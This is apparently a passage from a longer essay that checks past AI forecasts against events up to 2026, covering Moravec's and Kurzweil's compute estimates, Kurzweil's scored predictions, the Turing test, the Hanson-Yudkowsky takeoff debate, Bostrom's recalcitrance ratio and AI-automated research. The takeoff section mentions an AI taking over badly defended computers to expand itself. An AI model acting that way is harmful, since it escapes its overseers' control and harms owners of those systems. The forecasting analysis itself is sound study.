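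Moravec's price curve held up for a long time. It implied that a billion calculations per second would cost about $1 in 2015, and Grace (2015) found a price of about $3. By Grace's conversion, Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, equals about 4 × 10¹³ calculations per second as graphics card makers count them. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched at $999 in January 2025, has a peak of about 5.6 × 10¹³. A graphics card reaches its peak only on work that it can split into thousands of parallel pieces, and it needs a computer around it. Even so, Moravec's hardware forecast came true on time or nearly so, if his figure for the brain is right.

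### Kurzweil's calculation

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for the blind and speech-recognition systems, used the same method with a bigger brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's. The two men agreed on the number of neurons but disagreed about how much of their activity a computer has to reproduce. Moravec asked how many instructions an efficient program would need to match the useful output of a patch of tissue, which came to 1,000 a second per neuron. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Kurzweil counted the activity at every connection, which came to 200,000 calculations a second per neuron. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is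 Near* (2005), he also estimated 10¹⁶ calculations a second for a simulation of what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹, or 100 million per neuron, for one that includes the important details of every neuron and connection. The highest of these estimates is 100,000 times the lowest, and nobody could say which level of detail intelligence requires.

In his book, Kurzweil expected a $4,000 computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019. In Edge's *The Singularity*, a talk from the same period, he expected $1,000 of computing to reach that speed in about twenty years. In 2019 a graphics card at about $1,000, Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, had a peak of roughly 1.3 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary precision, about 1,500 times too few. The RTX 5080, a reasonable guide to what $1,000 buys in 2026, is still about 350 times too slow. Neural networks can use much cruder arithmetic, and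 Nvidia advertises up to 1.8 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second for the newer card under favourable conditions. Even by that generous measure the card is about 11 times too slow, so Kurzweil's hardware forecast for 2019 failed by all of these measures.

In 2000 he answered doubts about his figure for the brain by arguing that exponential growth is so fast that even a billionfold error would delay his predicted date by only a quarter of a century. A billion is about thirty doublings, so this assumes that computing power doubles every ten months. Between the two graphics cards, ordinary-precision performance at the same list price rose about fourfold in six years, a doubling every three years. At that pace a billionfold increase would take ninety years, so errors in the estimate of the brain matter a great deal.

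Kurzweil expected faster growth because he thought that the rate of growth was itself growing. The 2005 appendix derives this from three assumptions. Computing speed *V* is proportional to the world's knowledge *W* (*V* = *c*₁*W*). The resources *N* that people put into computing grow exponentially (*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)). Knowledge accumulates in proportion to both of them (d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*). Putting these together gives

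d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ e^(*c*₄*t*) *W*

whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. The result is very sensitive to the first assumption. Suppose that speed rises only with the square root of knowledge, so that quadrupling what engineers know merely doubles the speed of their computers. The same equations then give an ordinary exponential with a constant doubling time. Semiconductor engineers around 2000 had good reason to expect diminishing returns of this sort, since they could already see that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the gains in speed that it had brought before.

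Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity depends on computing power per dollar growing at an accelerating rate. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument, in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and the world spends $10¹² a year on computing. That buys a billion such computers, or 10²⁶ calculations per second, which Kurzweil took to be the combined capacity of all living human brains (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each). By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10²⁶, so each year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of humanity. To get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about fourteen years, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to double about every six months throughout. It is too early to judge the 2045 forecast, but by 2026 computing prices were far off the trend it assumes.

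### Does software follow hardware?

All these calculations estimate when a computer will be powerful enough. To predict when one will be intelligent, the forecaster must also assume that adequate programs will arrive soon after the hardware. Armstrong and Sotala found that such arguments often left out this premise. Moravec did state it, opening a chapter of *Robot* with the claim that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power".

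Moravec's main evidence was the slow progress of AI itself, which he attributed to a lack of computing power. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because researchers' budgets shrank, their numbers rose, and they moved from sharing the largest computers of the day to using cheap workstations. He therefore rejected the inference that hardware does little for intelligence. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive long distances and computers to take dictation. Reading programs relied on hand-built letter-shape detectors at 10 MIPS but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS.

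John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory and supervised Moravec there, wrote instead that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Neuroscientists and AI researchers made a similar objection to Kurzweil's forecast, as John Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). They said nobody had more than the faintest idea how to reproduce human intelligence. In his Edge talk, Kurzweil himself called the software the controversial part of his forecast, and he expected engineers to get it largely by learning how the brain works.

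Later events favour Moravec more than McCarthy. Backpropagation took a quarter of a century to become so useful, because it needed better chips and more data. Computers of the 1970s could not have run today's language models, however brilliant the researchers. But researchers also had to invent new network designs and training methods, and they needed a vast supply of digital text, which trends in computing prices had not predicted. Better hardware was necessary and made ideas much cheaper to test, but this does not show that hardware determines how fast AI advances.

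The premise is also hard to test, because Moravec could explain away failures. In 2008 a supercomputer passed 10¹⁵ calculations per second, ten times his estimate for the brain, and no human-like program followed. But he had already said that scientists would keep such machines for physics. Today's systems also don't match the picture of a mind in a $1,000 box. Moravec's argument about price assumed that each artificial worker would need its own machine, but the strongest language models run on expensive data-centre chips that many customers share.

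In 1998 he predicted that "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones customers would use, would process large sets of training examples under human supervision. Manufacturers would then copy the results into many smaller machines, so that each would be "born" educated. This is close to how companies now train and distribute neural networks. Kurzweil's expectation that brain research would supply the software was much less accurate. Engineers took the general idea of a network of simple units from biology, but they developed language models without scanning brains.

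### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the easiest of the four to check, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. IEEE Spectrum reports that in January 2010 he reviewed 108 of his own predictions for 2009. He rated 89 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years, for a combined 94.4%. In another count he got 127 of 147 right, or 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

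For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who had built the database of AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their marks, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers from the website Youtopia gave 30% and 57%. In 2020, another 34 assessors marked 105 statements about 2019. These longer-range predictions did worse, with 12% of marks true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecidable, 15% weakly false and 50% false (rounded).

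These are percentages of marks, and many assessors skipped questions, so the figures do not show what share of the statements came true. Averaging the marks for each statement gives a harsher result, with only three of the 105 statements about 2019 nearest to "true" and 32 nearest to "false". The assessors rated the forecast that society would still have an underclass as the most accurate. They agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they marked false. All five were about virtual reality, such as fully convincing artificial touch and telephone calls with three-dimensional images.

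In 2022, a software engineer graded Kurzweil even more strictly. He took a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions for years up to 2019 and read each one literally, so a prediction that named two things failed if only one had happened. He judged four of the 59 correct, or 7%, and thought those were mostly dull, such as the forecast that the world economy would not collapse.

| Grader | What they graded | Right, or mostly right |
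|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, another count | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% of marks |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% of marks |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% of marks |
| Strict reader in 2022 | 59 predictions for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil replied that critics picked out his failures and read him short-sightedly. The first complaint was fair against a blogger who had listed seven apparent errors out of 108 predictions. His defences of individual predictions are weaker. He had written that by 2009 eyeglasses would contain displays that project images into the wearer's eyes. He counted this as correct because such glasses existed, and said he had never promised they would be common. He had also written that three-dimensional chips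 would be "commonly used", and he said that they were, but a 2008 market survey forecast that they would make up only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest, by 2015. Rennie pointed out that Kurzweil accused his critics of reading too literally while relying on his exact wording to defend himself.

The way a grader divides the text also changes the result. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true, then wondered in the discussion below *Assessing Kurzweil* whether the second half deserved a mark at all. A forecaster can raise his percentage by adding safe remarks to bold ones. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance for forecasts this specific, but he agreed that nobody had a good way to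 work out what chance would be. The percentages measure how often Kurzweil was right, but they are very little evidence of his skill without a rival forecaster who answered the same questions in 1999.

The safest conclusion from the table is that he greatly overrated his own record. I also expect any collection of twenty-year technology forecasts would do badly under the strict reader's rules, which give no credit for a near miss.

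Kurzweil's optimism was shared by the Extropians, the mailing-list futurists who supplied many of the entries in Armstrong's database. In 1995, seven of them, including the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened. Both forecasts depend on progress in biology and nanotechnology, where Kurzweil was also far too optimistic, so they don't test what the group expected of learning programs.

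### The AI forecasts for 2019, rescored

The overall percentages cover predictions about virtual reality, medicine and nanotechnology as well as AI. In the table below, "late" means that something Kurzweil expected by 2019 had happened by 2026, and "wrong" means that it had still not happened or had happened by another method.

| Kurzweil's statement about 2019 | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
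| People routinely use translating machines in conversation | Phone apps translate speech well enough for travel and much business | Right, and roughly on time |
| Massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use | Neural networks are everywhere; genetic algorithms (which "breed" solutions by random variation and selection) are a minor tool | Half right |
| Computers create their own art and music, in every field of the arts | Programs produce pictures, songs, prose and video on request | Late |
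| People begin to have deep relationships with automated personalities | Many people use chatbots as companions | Late |
| People speak to assistants with chosen personalities instead of using keyboards | The assistants exist, and most people still type | Late on assistants, wrong on keyboards |
| Simulated teachers do most of the teaching | Students use chatbots heavily, but human teachers still run schools | Wrong |
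| Household robots are ubiquitous and reliable | Robot vacuum cleaners are common, general helpers are not | Wrong |
| Computers do most of the driving | Driverless taxis work in some cities, and people do most of the driving | Wrong |
| Engineers take the brain's algorithms for building itself and use an evolutionary process to wire their neural networks | Engineers design the networks and train them mostly by backpropagation | Wrong on method |

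Kurzweil's AI forecasts look much better in 2026 than they did to the assessors in 2020. Programs that made pictures and music to order became common only a few years after the date he gave, a small error for a book published in 1999. By 2020, a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* had remarked that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. This is odd, because he derived his software forecasts from his hardware forecasts. Programs that could talk and draw arrived while a $1,000 computer still had hundreds of times less computing power than he estimated for the brain. Either his estimate was too high for these tasks, or data centres provided the necessary power by pooling expensive chips rather than the cheap ones he expected.

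Calling his forecasts "late" is lenient, however, because most of them say that something will exist, and more time can only help such a forecast. Some of his defenders think he is ten years early, so the 2019 list should come true in 2029. Others think events take twice as long as he expects, which would move the date to 2039. Neither correction fits the individual items well. Translation was about on time and artificial art was a few years late, while nobody can give a date for artificial touch that fools the person feeling it. The items that failed, such as driving, housework and schooling, require either reliable action in the physical world or the reorganisation of an institution, and a program can do well in conversation without providing either.

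### 2029 and the Turing test

Kurzweil's most famous date, 2029, is still three years away. As *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes, he has often given it as the year when a machine will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", and he expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. He also makes a narrower prediction for 2029, that a computer will pass as human in conversation, and has bet Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 on it.

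Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge questions a person and a machine by text and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play this game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a test close to Turing's version. Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then decided which was the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular human personality, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same kind of instruction, was chosen 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program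 that mostly turns the user's remarks into questions, was chosen 23% of the time.

If judges choose the machine 73% of the time, they identify it correctly only 27% of the time, far below the 70% in Turing's forecast. He was therefore right about the capability, but his date was about twenty-five years too early. The experiment is good evidence for this because it used ELIZA as a control, and judges who were guessing or not trying would not have rejected ELIZA so often.

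The result doesn't settle Kurzweil's bet, which has much stricter rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' rankings must place it as at least as human as two of the three people. In two hours a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game or set a long problem, while many judges in a five-minute test make small talk. GPT-4.5 persuaded judges only 36% of the time when its instructions didn't give it a personality to adopt, which suggests that the short test depends heavily on tone and style.

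Even if Kurzweil wins, his larger claim, which covers "everything that any human being can do," will remain open, because a program can pass for a person in conversation without being able to rewire a house or look after a child. In 1999 many AI researchers would have dismissed 2029 as too early for either claim. The conversational one now looks quite likely to come true on time, but the larger one will need very rapid progress in robotics over the next three years.

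## The intelligence explosion reaches a wide readership, 2008–2015

Between 2008 and 2015, Good's idea of an intelligence explosion spread from a few blogs to a bestselling book and a popular online essay. Neural networks made a comeback in the same years, but writers who expected an explosion seldom said much about them, and some neural network researchers thought human-level machines were depressingly far away.

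### A contest and a photograph

From 2010, researchers held a yearly competition for programs that classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million pictures labelled by people paid online. The programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. They could suggest five labels for each new picture, and it counted as an error only if none of the five was right. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-best entry.

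Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, that most vision researchers had thought this impossible because they believed a vision system had to be designed by hand by someone who understood the task. The field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design one. The Toronto network then cut the error rate by about two-fifths in a contest the field took seriously. A smaller improvement might not have changed the researchers' minds.

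The network had eight trained layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights. In the 1990s, error signals had faded as they passed back through the layers of deep networks, which made them hard to train. This network avoided much of that fading because each unit output zero if its weighted sum was negative and the sum itself if it was positive. An active unit therefore had a slope of exactly 1 and did not weaken the signal. In a smaller test, a network of these units reached a given error rate six times faster than one with smooth units. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, which made it harder for the network to memorise them. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

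"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) predicted that its results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. By 2015 the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition had fallen below 4%. The winners had also redesigned their networks, which now had up to 152 layers, so faster hardware and more data did not account for all of the improvement. Even so, the paper predicted the method of progress better than any of the famous books of the period.

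Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford doctoral student who later helped to found OpenAI, was much gloomier that October. In *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), he discussed a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. To see why the picture is funny, a viewer has to recognise that some of the people are reflections, know how a scale works, and realise that the man can't see the foot. The viewer must also guess that the reading will confuse him and that the onlookers already know this.

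Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" by comparison, and cited ImageNet as an example of its narrow tests. He doubted that more data and a few tricks would be enough, and suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

Karpathy gave no date, so "really, really far away" is hard to score, but few readers would have guessed eleven years. By 2023, language models that accepted images could explain many visual jokes. This photograph is now a poor test because explanations of it are all over the internet, but the models can handle unfamiliar pictures too. Karpathy's suspicion that such models would need bodies was wrong. He was right that finding suitable training data would be a central problem. Much of the knowledge he listed, such as people's anxiety about their weight, was available in ordinary text.

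### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist without a university post, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a shared blog about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in more than 700 pages. "Foom" is meant to be the sound of a machine suddenly becoming far more intelligent than anything else on Earth.

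Yudkowsky put his main argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), comparing self-improvement to compound interest. Suppose that someone holds £100 of bonds paying 5% a year. If they keep the interest in a drawer, they have £350 after fifty years. If they buy more bonds with it, they have about £1,147. In the first case the amount grows as *y* = *mt*, and in the second it follows

d*y*/d*t* = *my*

where *m* is the rate of return. Human brains had stayed roughly the same while people improved their technology. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thought would be reinvesting, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky expected one of two results. The improvements would soon stop leading to further improvements, or they would come faster and faster. He thought that a smooth, gentle rise would require the difficulty of research to increase at exactly the right rate,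 which was unlikely.

He also described several ways in which a slow process might suddenly speed up:

- An AI on a thousand processors might take over badly defended computers or rent a much bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, every later improvement would then run on all that hardware.
- Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of similar apes, but people are vastly more capable. Perhaps a few last changes to a design make an enormous difference.
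- An AI might reach the point of understanding AI research as well as its makers do. Yudkowsky's test was whether it could rewrite the field's standard textbook, and he expected the real explosion at about that time.

He declined to calculate a date or a growth curve, but he did estimate how long the explosion itself would take, using what he called a fairly naive version of the argument. He thought an AI running on two-gigahertz processors would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps or more than 10¹⁹. At two billion steps a second, 10¹⁵ steps take about six days and 10¹⁹ take about 160 years. He considered an outcome between a week and a century unlikely because that range is fairly small on a logarithmic scale.

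This is a weak argument, and readers of *Hard Takeoff* identified its main problems at the time. One pointed out that *m* in the equation can have any value. With compound growth of 3% a year, capability doubles every 23 years, and at 3% a day it doubles every 23 days. Neither rate requires a delicate balance. A reader called Phil objected that people would do all the early work on an AI, possibly for many years, and that even a very intelligent AI would depend for a time on people to build its parts. The speed of human work would therefore limit AI progress at first, which was a good reason to expect a speed in the range Yudkowsky considered improbable.

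Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to improve one another, and keep everything secret until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, many years before most people had heard of them. But the team was never extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's output had fed back into his work too slowly, since the mouse did not make the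 engineers smarter.

Hanson thought growth could become very fast. In a 2000 paper, he estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under modern industry. The two transitions multiplied the growth rate by about 246 and 144. If another transition increased it by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. In the debate, he guessed a doubling time of between a week and a month. But he doubted that one small team would leave everyone else behind. He expected the new machines to be mostly brain emulations (detailed computer copies of particular people's brains), with many owners who traded with each other and copied each other's ideas.

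Hanson's extrapolation rests on only three periods of growth. In a later essay, he expected the next transition to last roughly a decade. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to that essay, questions what rule justifies continuing such a trend. The objection is fair, because even if both past transitions had been similar, nothing about farming and factories explains why AI should follow the same pattern.

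The two men also debated in person in 2011. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson says he doubts that one team could find a design so powerful that it would go "from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a set of open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. This framing was more useful than the choice between a week and a century because researchers could, at least in principle, measure those returns.

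### The method neither of them expected

Neither debater based his case on neural networks. Hanson was fond of Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense facts into a database since 1984. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was so empty that he wouldn't fear it even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He instead imagined an AI that examined and rewrote its own code.

The most accurate description of today's systems in *Hard Takeoff* is in a reader's comment. The reader expected an AI's code to be small and already well optimised, and its "mind" to be a vast number of learned coefficients, perhaps in a neural network. Such an AI might understand its own network no better than people understand their brains, so it could gain little by rewriting its code. Language models fit this description closely. A short program trains billions of weights whose meaning researchers are still trying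 to work out. The comment was less accurate about the limits of improvement, since engineers have found many ways to improve the training code, and AI systems now help them do it.

In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued again, this time about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go by self-play, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that a fairly simple design had become stronger by doing without centuries of human knowledge. He thought this fitted his picture of intelligence much better than Hanson's, in which progress comes from accumulating many specialised pieces. Hanson answered that computer scientists had always had simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that these tools had not brought anyone close to general intelligence.

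Hanson was right that success at Go showed little about general intelligence. The language models that followed supported Yudkowsky's position more, because they use one fairly simple design for translation, programming, conversation and much else. But they learned their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's view that a capable mind needs a great deal of accumulated content.

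Hanson did better on who would build the machines. No small team has pulled far ahead of everyone else. Large companies employing thousands of people build the leading models, and rivals usually match a new ability within months. In 2008 he had listed information leaks among the things that stop one competitor from winning everything, and that is largely what happened. But his main expectation about method failed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made his position less relevant. In 2018 the researcher Paul Christiano took over the case for gradual change without relying on emulations, though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

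### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought these arguments to far more people in *Superintelligence* (2014). He gave the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

*I* is the system's intelligence, and *O* is "optimization power", the amount of skilled effort going into improving it. *R* is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. At first *O* comes from human researchers. The system contributes more of the effort as it becomes more capable, and most of it after a point that Bostrom called the crossover.

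The result depends heavily on how *R* changes. Suppose a system does all the work of improving itself, so *O* equals *I*. Its intelligence starts at 1 and its recalcitrance at 10, with time measured in months. The time for each doubling of intelligence is then as follows.

| Recalcitrance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |
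| Stays the same | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Falls in proportion to intelligence | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1.25 months |

In the last case, intelligence in the equation becomes infinite after ten months. No real machine could do this, but it could still improve a great deal before reaching a physical limit. In the first case, a system that works entirely on itself improves at a steady pace and never explodes. The formula therefore can't settle whether there will be an explosion unless someone measures recalcitrance, and in 2014 nobody had a good way to do that, or even an agreed unit of intelligence.

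Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, lasting decades or centuries, from moderate ones lasting months or years and fast ones lasting minutes, hours or days. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. One of his reasons was that a new AI might have plenty of unused hardware to expand into. Another was that a system that had just learned to read well could read everything on the internet and improve very quickly.

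The way companies built language models weakened both of these reasons. The models took in much of the internet during pre-training, while they were still far below human ability at most things, so they used up part of that easy knowledge before there was a general intelligence to exploit it. Companies were also already training models on as many chips as they could get. A newly capable system could still find better ways to use those chips, but it probably wouldn't find thousands of times as many sitting idle.

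Bostrom gave no firm date. He thought human-level machines had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, but might come much sooner or much later. He surveyed several routes to superintelligence, including conventional AI, brain emulation, selecting embryos for intelligence and connecting brains to computers. He discussed neural networks mainly as one item in his history of AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had also deliberately considered several routes. They argued that people underestimate how likely an outcome is when it can happen in many different ways, and that an intelligence explosion was such an outcome.

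Leaving the method open was reasonable, because nobody in 2012 could be sure which method would work, but it made the argument harder to test. If neural networks had failed, a believer could have expected the explosion to come from emulations instead, and the success of neural networks is no evidence for the explosion in particular. As a result, the books also offered little advice about which research to watch.

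### Urban's two and a half hours

In January 2015 Tim Urban published a long two-part essay, *The AI Revolution*, on his blog *Wait But Why*. He combined Kurzweil's ideas about accelerating technology with Bostrom's ideas about superintelligence and illustrated both with stick figures. For many readers without a technical background, this was the first full account of these ideas they had seen.

One of Urban's scenarios starts after decades of slow progress, when an AI reaches a four-year-old's general understanding of the world. Within an hour it works out a theory that unites general relativity and quantum mechanics, and ninety minutes after that it is 170,000 times as intelligent as a person. Urban presented this as a possibility, not a forecast. He took his dates from surveys, quoting a median of 2040 for human-level AI and 2060 for superintelligence. He explained neural networks in a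 short passage on ways to imitate the brain, alongside brain emulation and programs that evolve.

The scenario depends on picturing intelligence as a staircase, with a chicken a few steps below a chimpanzee and the dullest human just below Einstein. Because the steps between people are so small, an AI climbing it would seem to pass all of humanity almost at once. Language models don't fit on any single step. They could write competent essays while still failing puzzles that a child could solve, and for several years they improved much faster in some skills than in others. Even in programming, where progress has been among the fastest, they have taken years to go from childish to expert performance.

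| Writer | Date | Method | Speed once it starts | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | None | An AI that redesigns itself | Probably under a week, or over a century | Not yet tested; the approach to it has been gradual |
| Hanson, 2008 | None | Probably brain emulations | An economy that doubles every week to month | Wrong on method; no such growth yet |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Perhaps by mid-century | Several possible | Probably months or less, possibly years | Date open; speed not yet tested |
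| Urban, 2015 | 2040 and 2060, from surveys | Several possible | Two and a half hours in his scenario | Dates open; the starting point was wrong |

The verdict "not yet tested" is generous to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Their forecasts of speed apply only after a machine can do most of the research, so gradual progress before then cannot refute them. But many readers of these works expected human-level AI to come out of a laboratory suddenly, with little public warning. The works prepared them badly for a long period in which hundreds of millions of people were already using weaker versions.

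### Founders, donors and a retraction

Some readers redirected their money and their careers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In *Genius Makers* (2021), the journalist Cade Metz describes how Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis went to the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, to meet the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced them, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

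Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. Sam Altman recommended the book on his blog the next month, and that December he and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI, whose backers pledged $1 billion. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

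If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped to start the kind of careless race to build such machines that he had wanted to prevent. Altman may have been partly teasing him, and Google and others would probably have developed neural networks anyway. Still, these cases show that a forecast can affect events whether or not it is correct. Investors in DeepMind could make money even if they were wrong to expect a takeoff lasting days, because they needed to believe only that very powerful AI was possible and worth a bet.

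Other people heard the same arguments and were unimpressed. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He was dismayed that they talked more about AI than about global poverty, and criticised them in an article for Vox. He withdrew this criticism in 2026 in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calling it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. The people he had met at the conference included Chris Olah, who later helped found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the character of its Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety laboratory Redwood Research.

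He gives two reasons for his mistake. He had assumed that if the concern were serious, universities, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it. He had also been prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism and required several leaps of imagination. He notes that in the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not yet exist and nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

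Matthews's admission carries some weight because it is embarrassing, though he now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. The admission is narrower than its title suggests, since he retracts his dismissal of AI as a subject but still doubts some of the more extreme forecasts of growth. He also picked the three careers he describes after they had succeeded. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved into AI safety full-time when he met them, and he says that these people disagreed about the danger then and still do. Their success shows that AI was worth taking seriously in 2015, but it is not evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

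Some sympathetic donors did not expect AI soon. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of controlling funding on the basis of bad estimates, with a median of about thirty years to human-level AI as late as 2020. A researcher with some inside knowledge replied that this described the organisation's views roughly correctly, but that the estimate had made little difference to grants for technical research. People who worried about AI preferred to plan for early arrival, because their work was most likely to matter in that case. By this account, Open Philanthropy's best decision was to spend heavily on preparing for early AI, even though it considered early arrival less likely than not.

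### Has an explosion begun?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, considers a narrower version of the old argument. If AI systems took over all the work of AI research and development, progress might become extremely fast as they improved their own software, even without a matching increase in hardware. When the paper came out, the best systems could already beat human experts at some research tasks with a two-hour limit, but people did better when both had more time.

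In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

Bostrom's ratio helps explain how both findings can be true. If people do as much work as before and AI adds enough to account for 26% of the new total, that total is 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times the old one. With recalcitrance unchanged, progress would be about 35% faster. To double the pace through extra labour alone, AI would have to do half the work, which is also where Bostrom put the crossover. The real gain could easily be smaller than 35%, because researchers have to wait for experiments to run, and more ideas are of limited use without more chips to test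 them on.

The missing doubling is poor evidence against a future explosion, but it does count against claims that one is already well under way. The rise in AI's share of the work from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but a company could hand over most of its research to AI without speeding up progress if the remaining problems became harder. Measurements of the pace of progress over the next few years would be much better evidence. If AI's share passes half and progress still doesn't accelerate, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) must be rising about as fast as the effort, which is the kind of balance Yudkowsky thought improbable.

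His idea of a threshold already looks doubtful. He expected a sharp break at about the time an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do. Today's systems can explain his chosen textbook, write and run experiments, and suggest improvements to training methods, but they still need people to choose the problems and catch mistakes, so they seem to be crossing his threshold one skill at a time. Phil commented in 2008 that AI would spend years improving at the pace of the people who built it, which described the period up to 2026 better than the post he was answering did.

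### Machines that pursue the wrong objective

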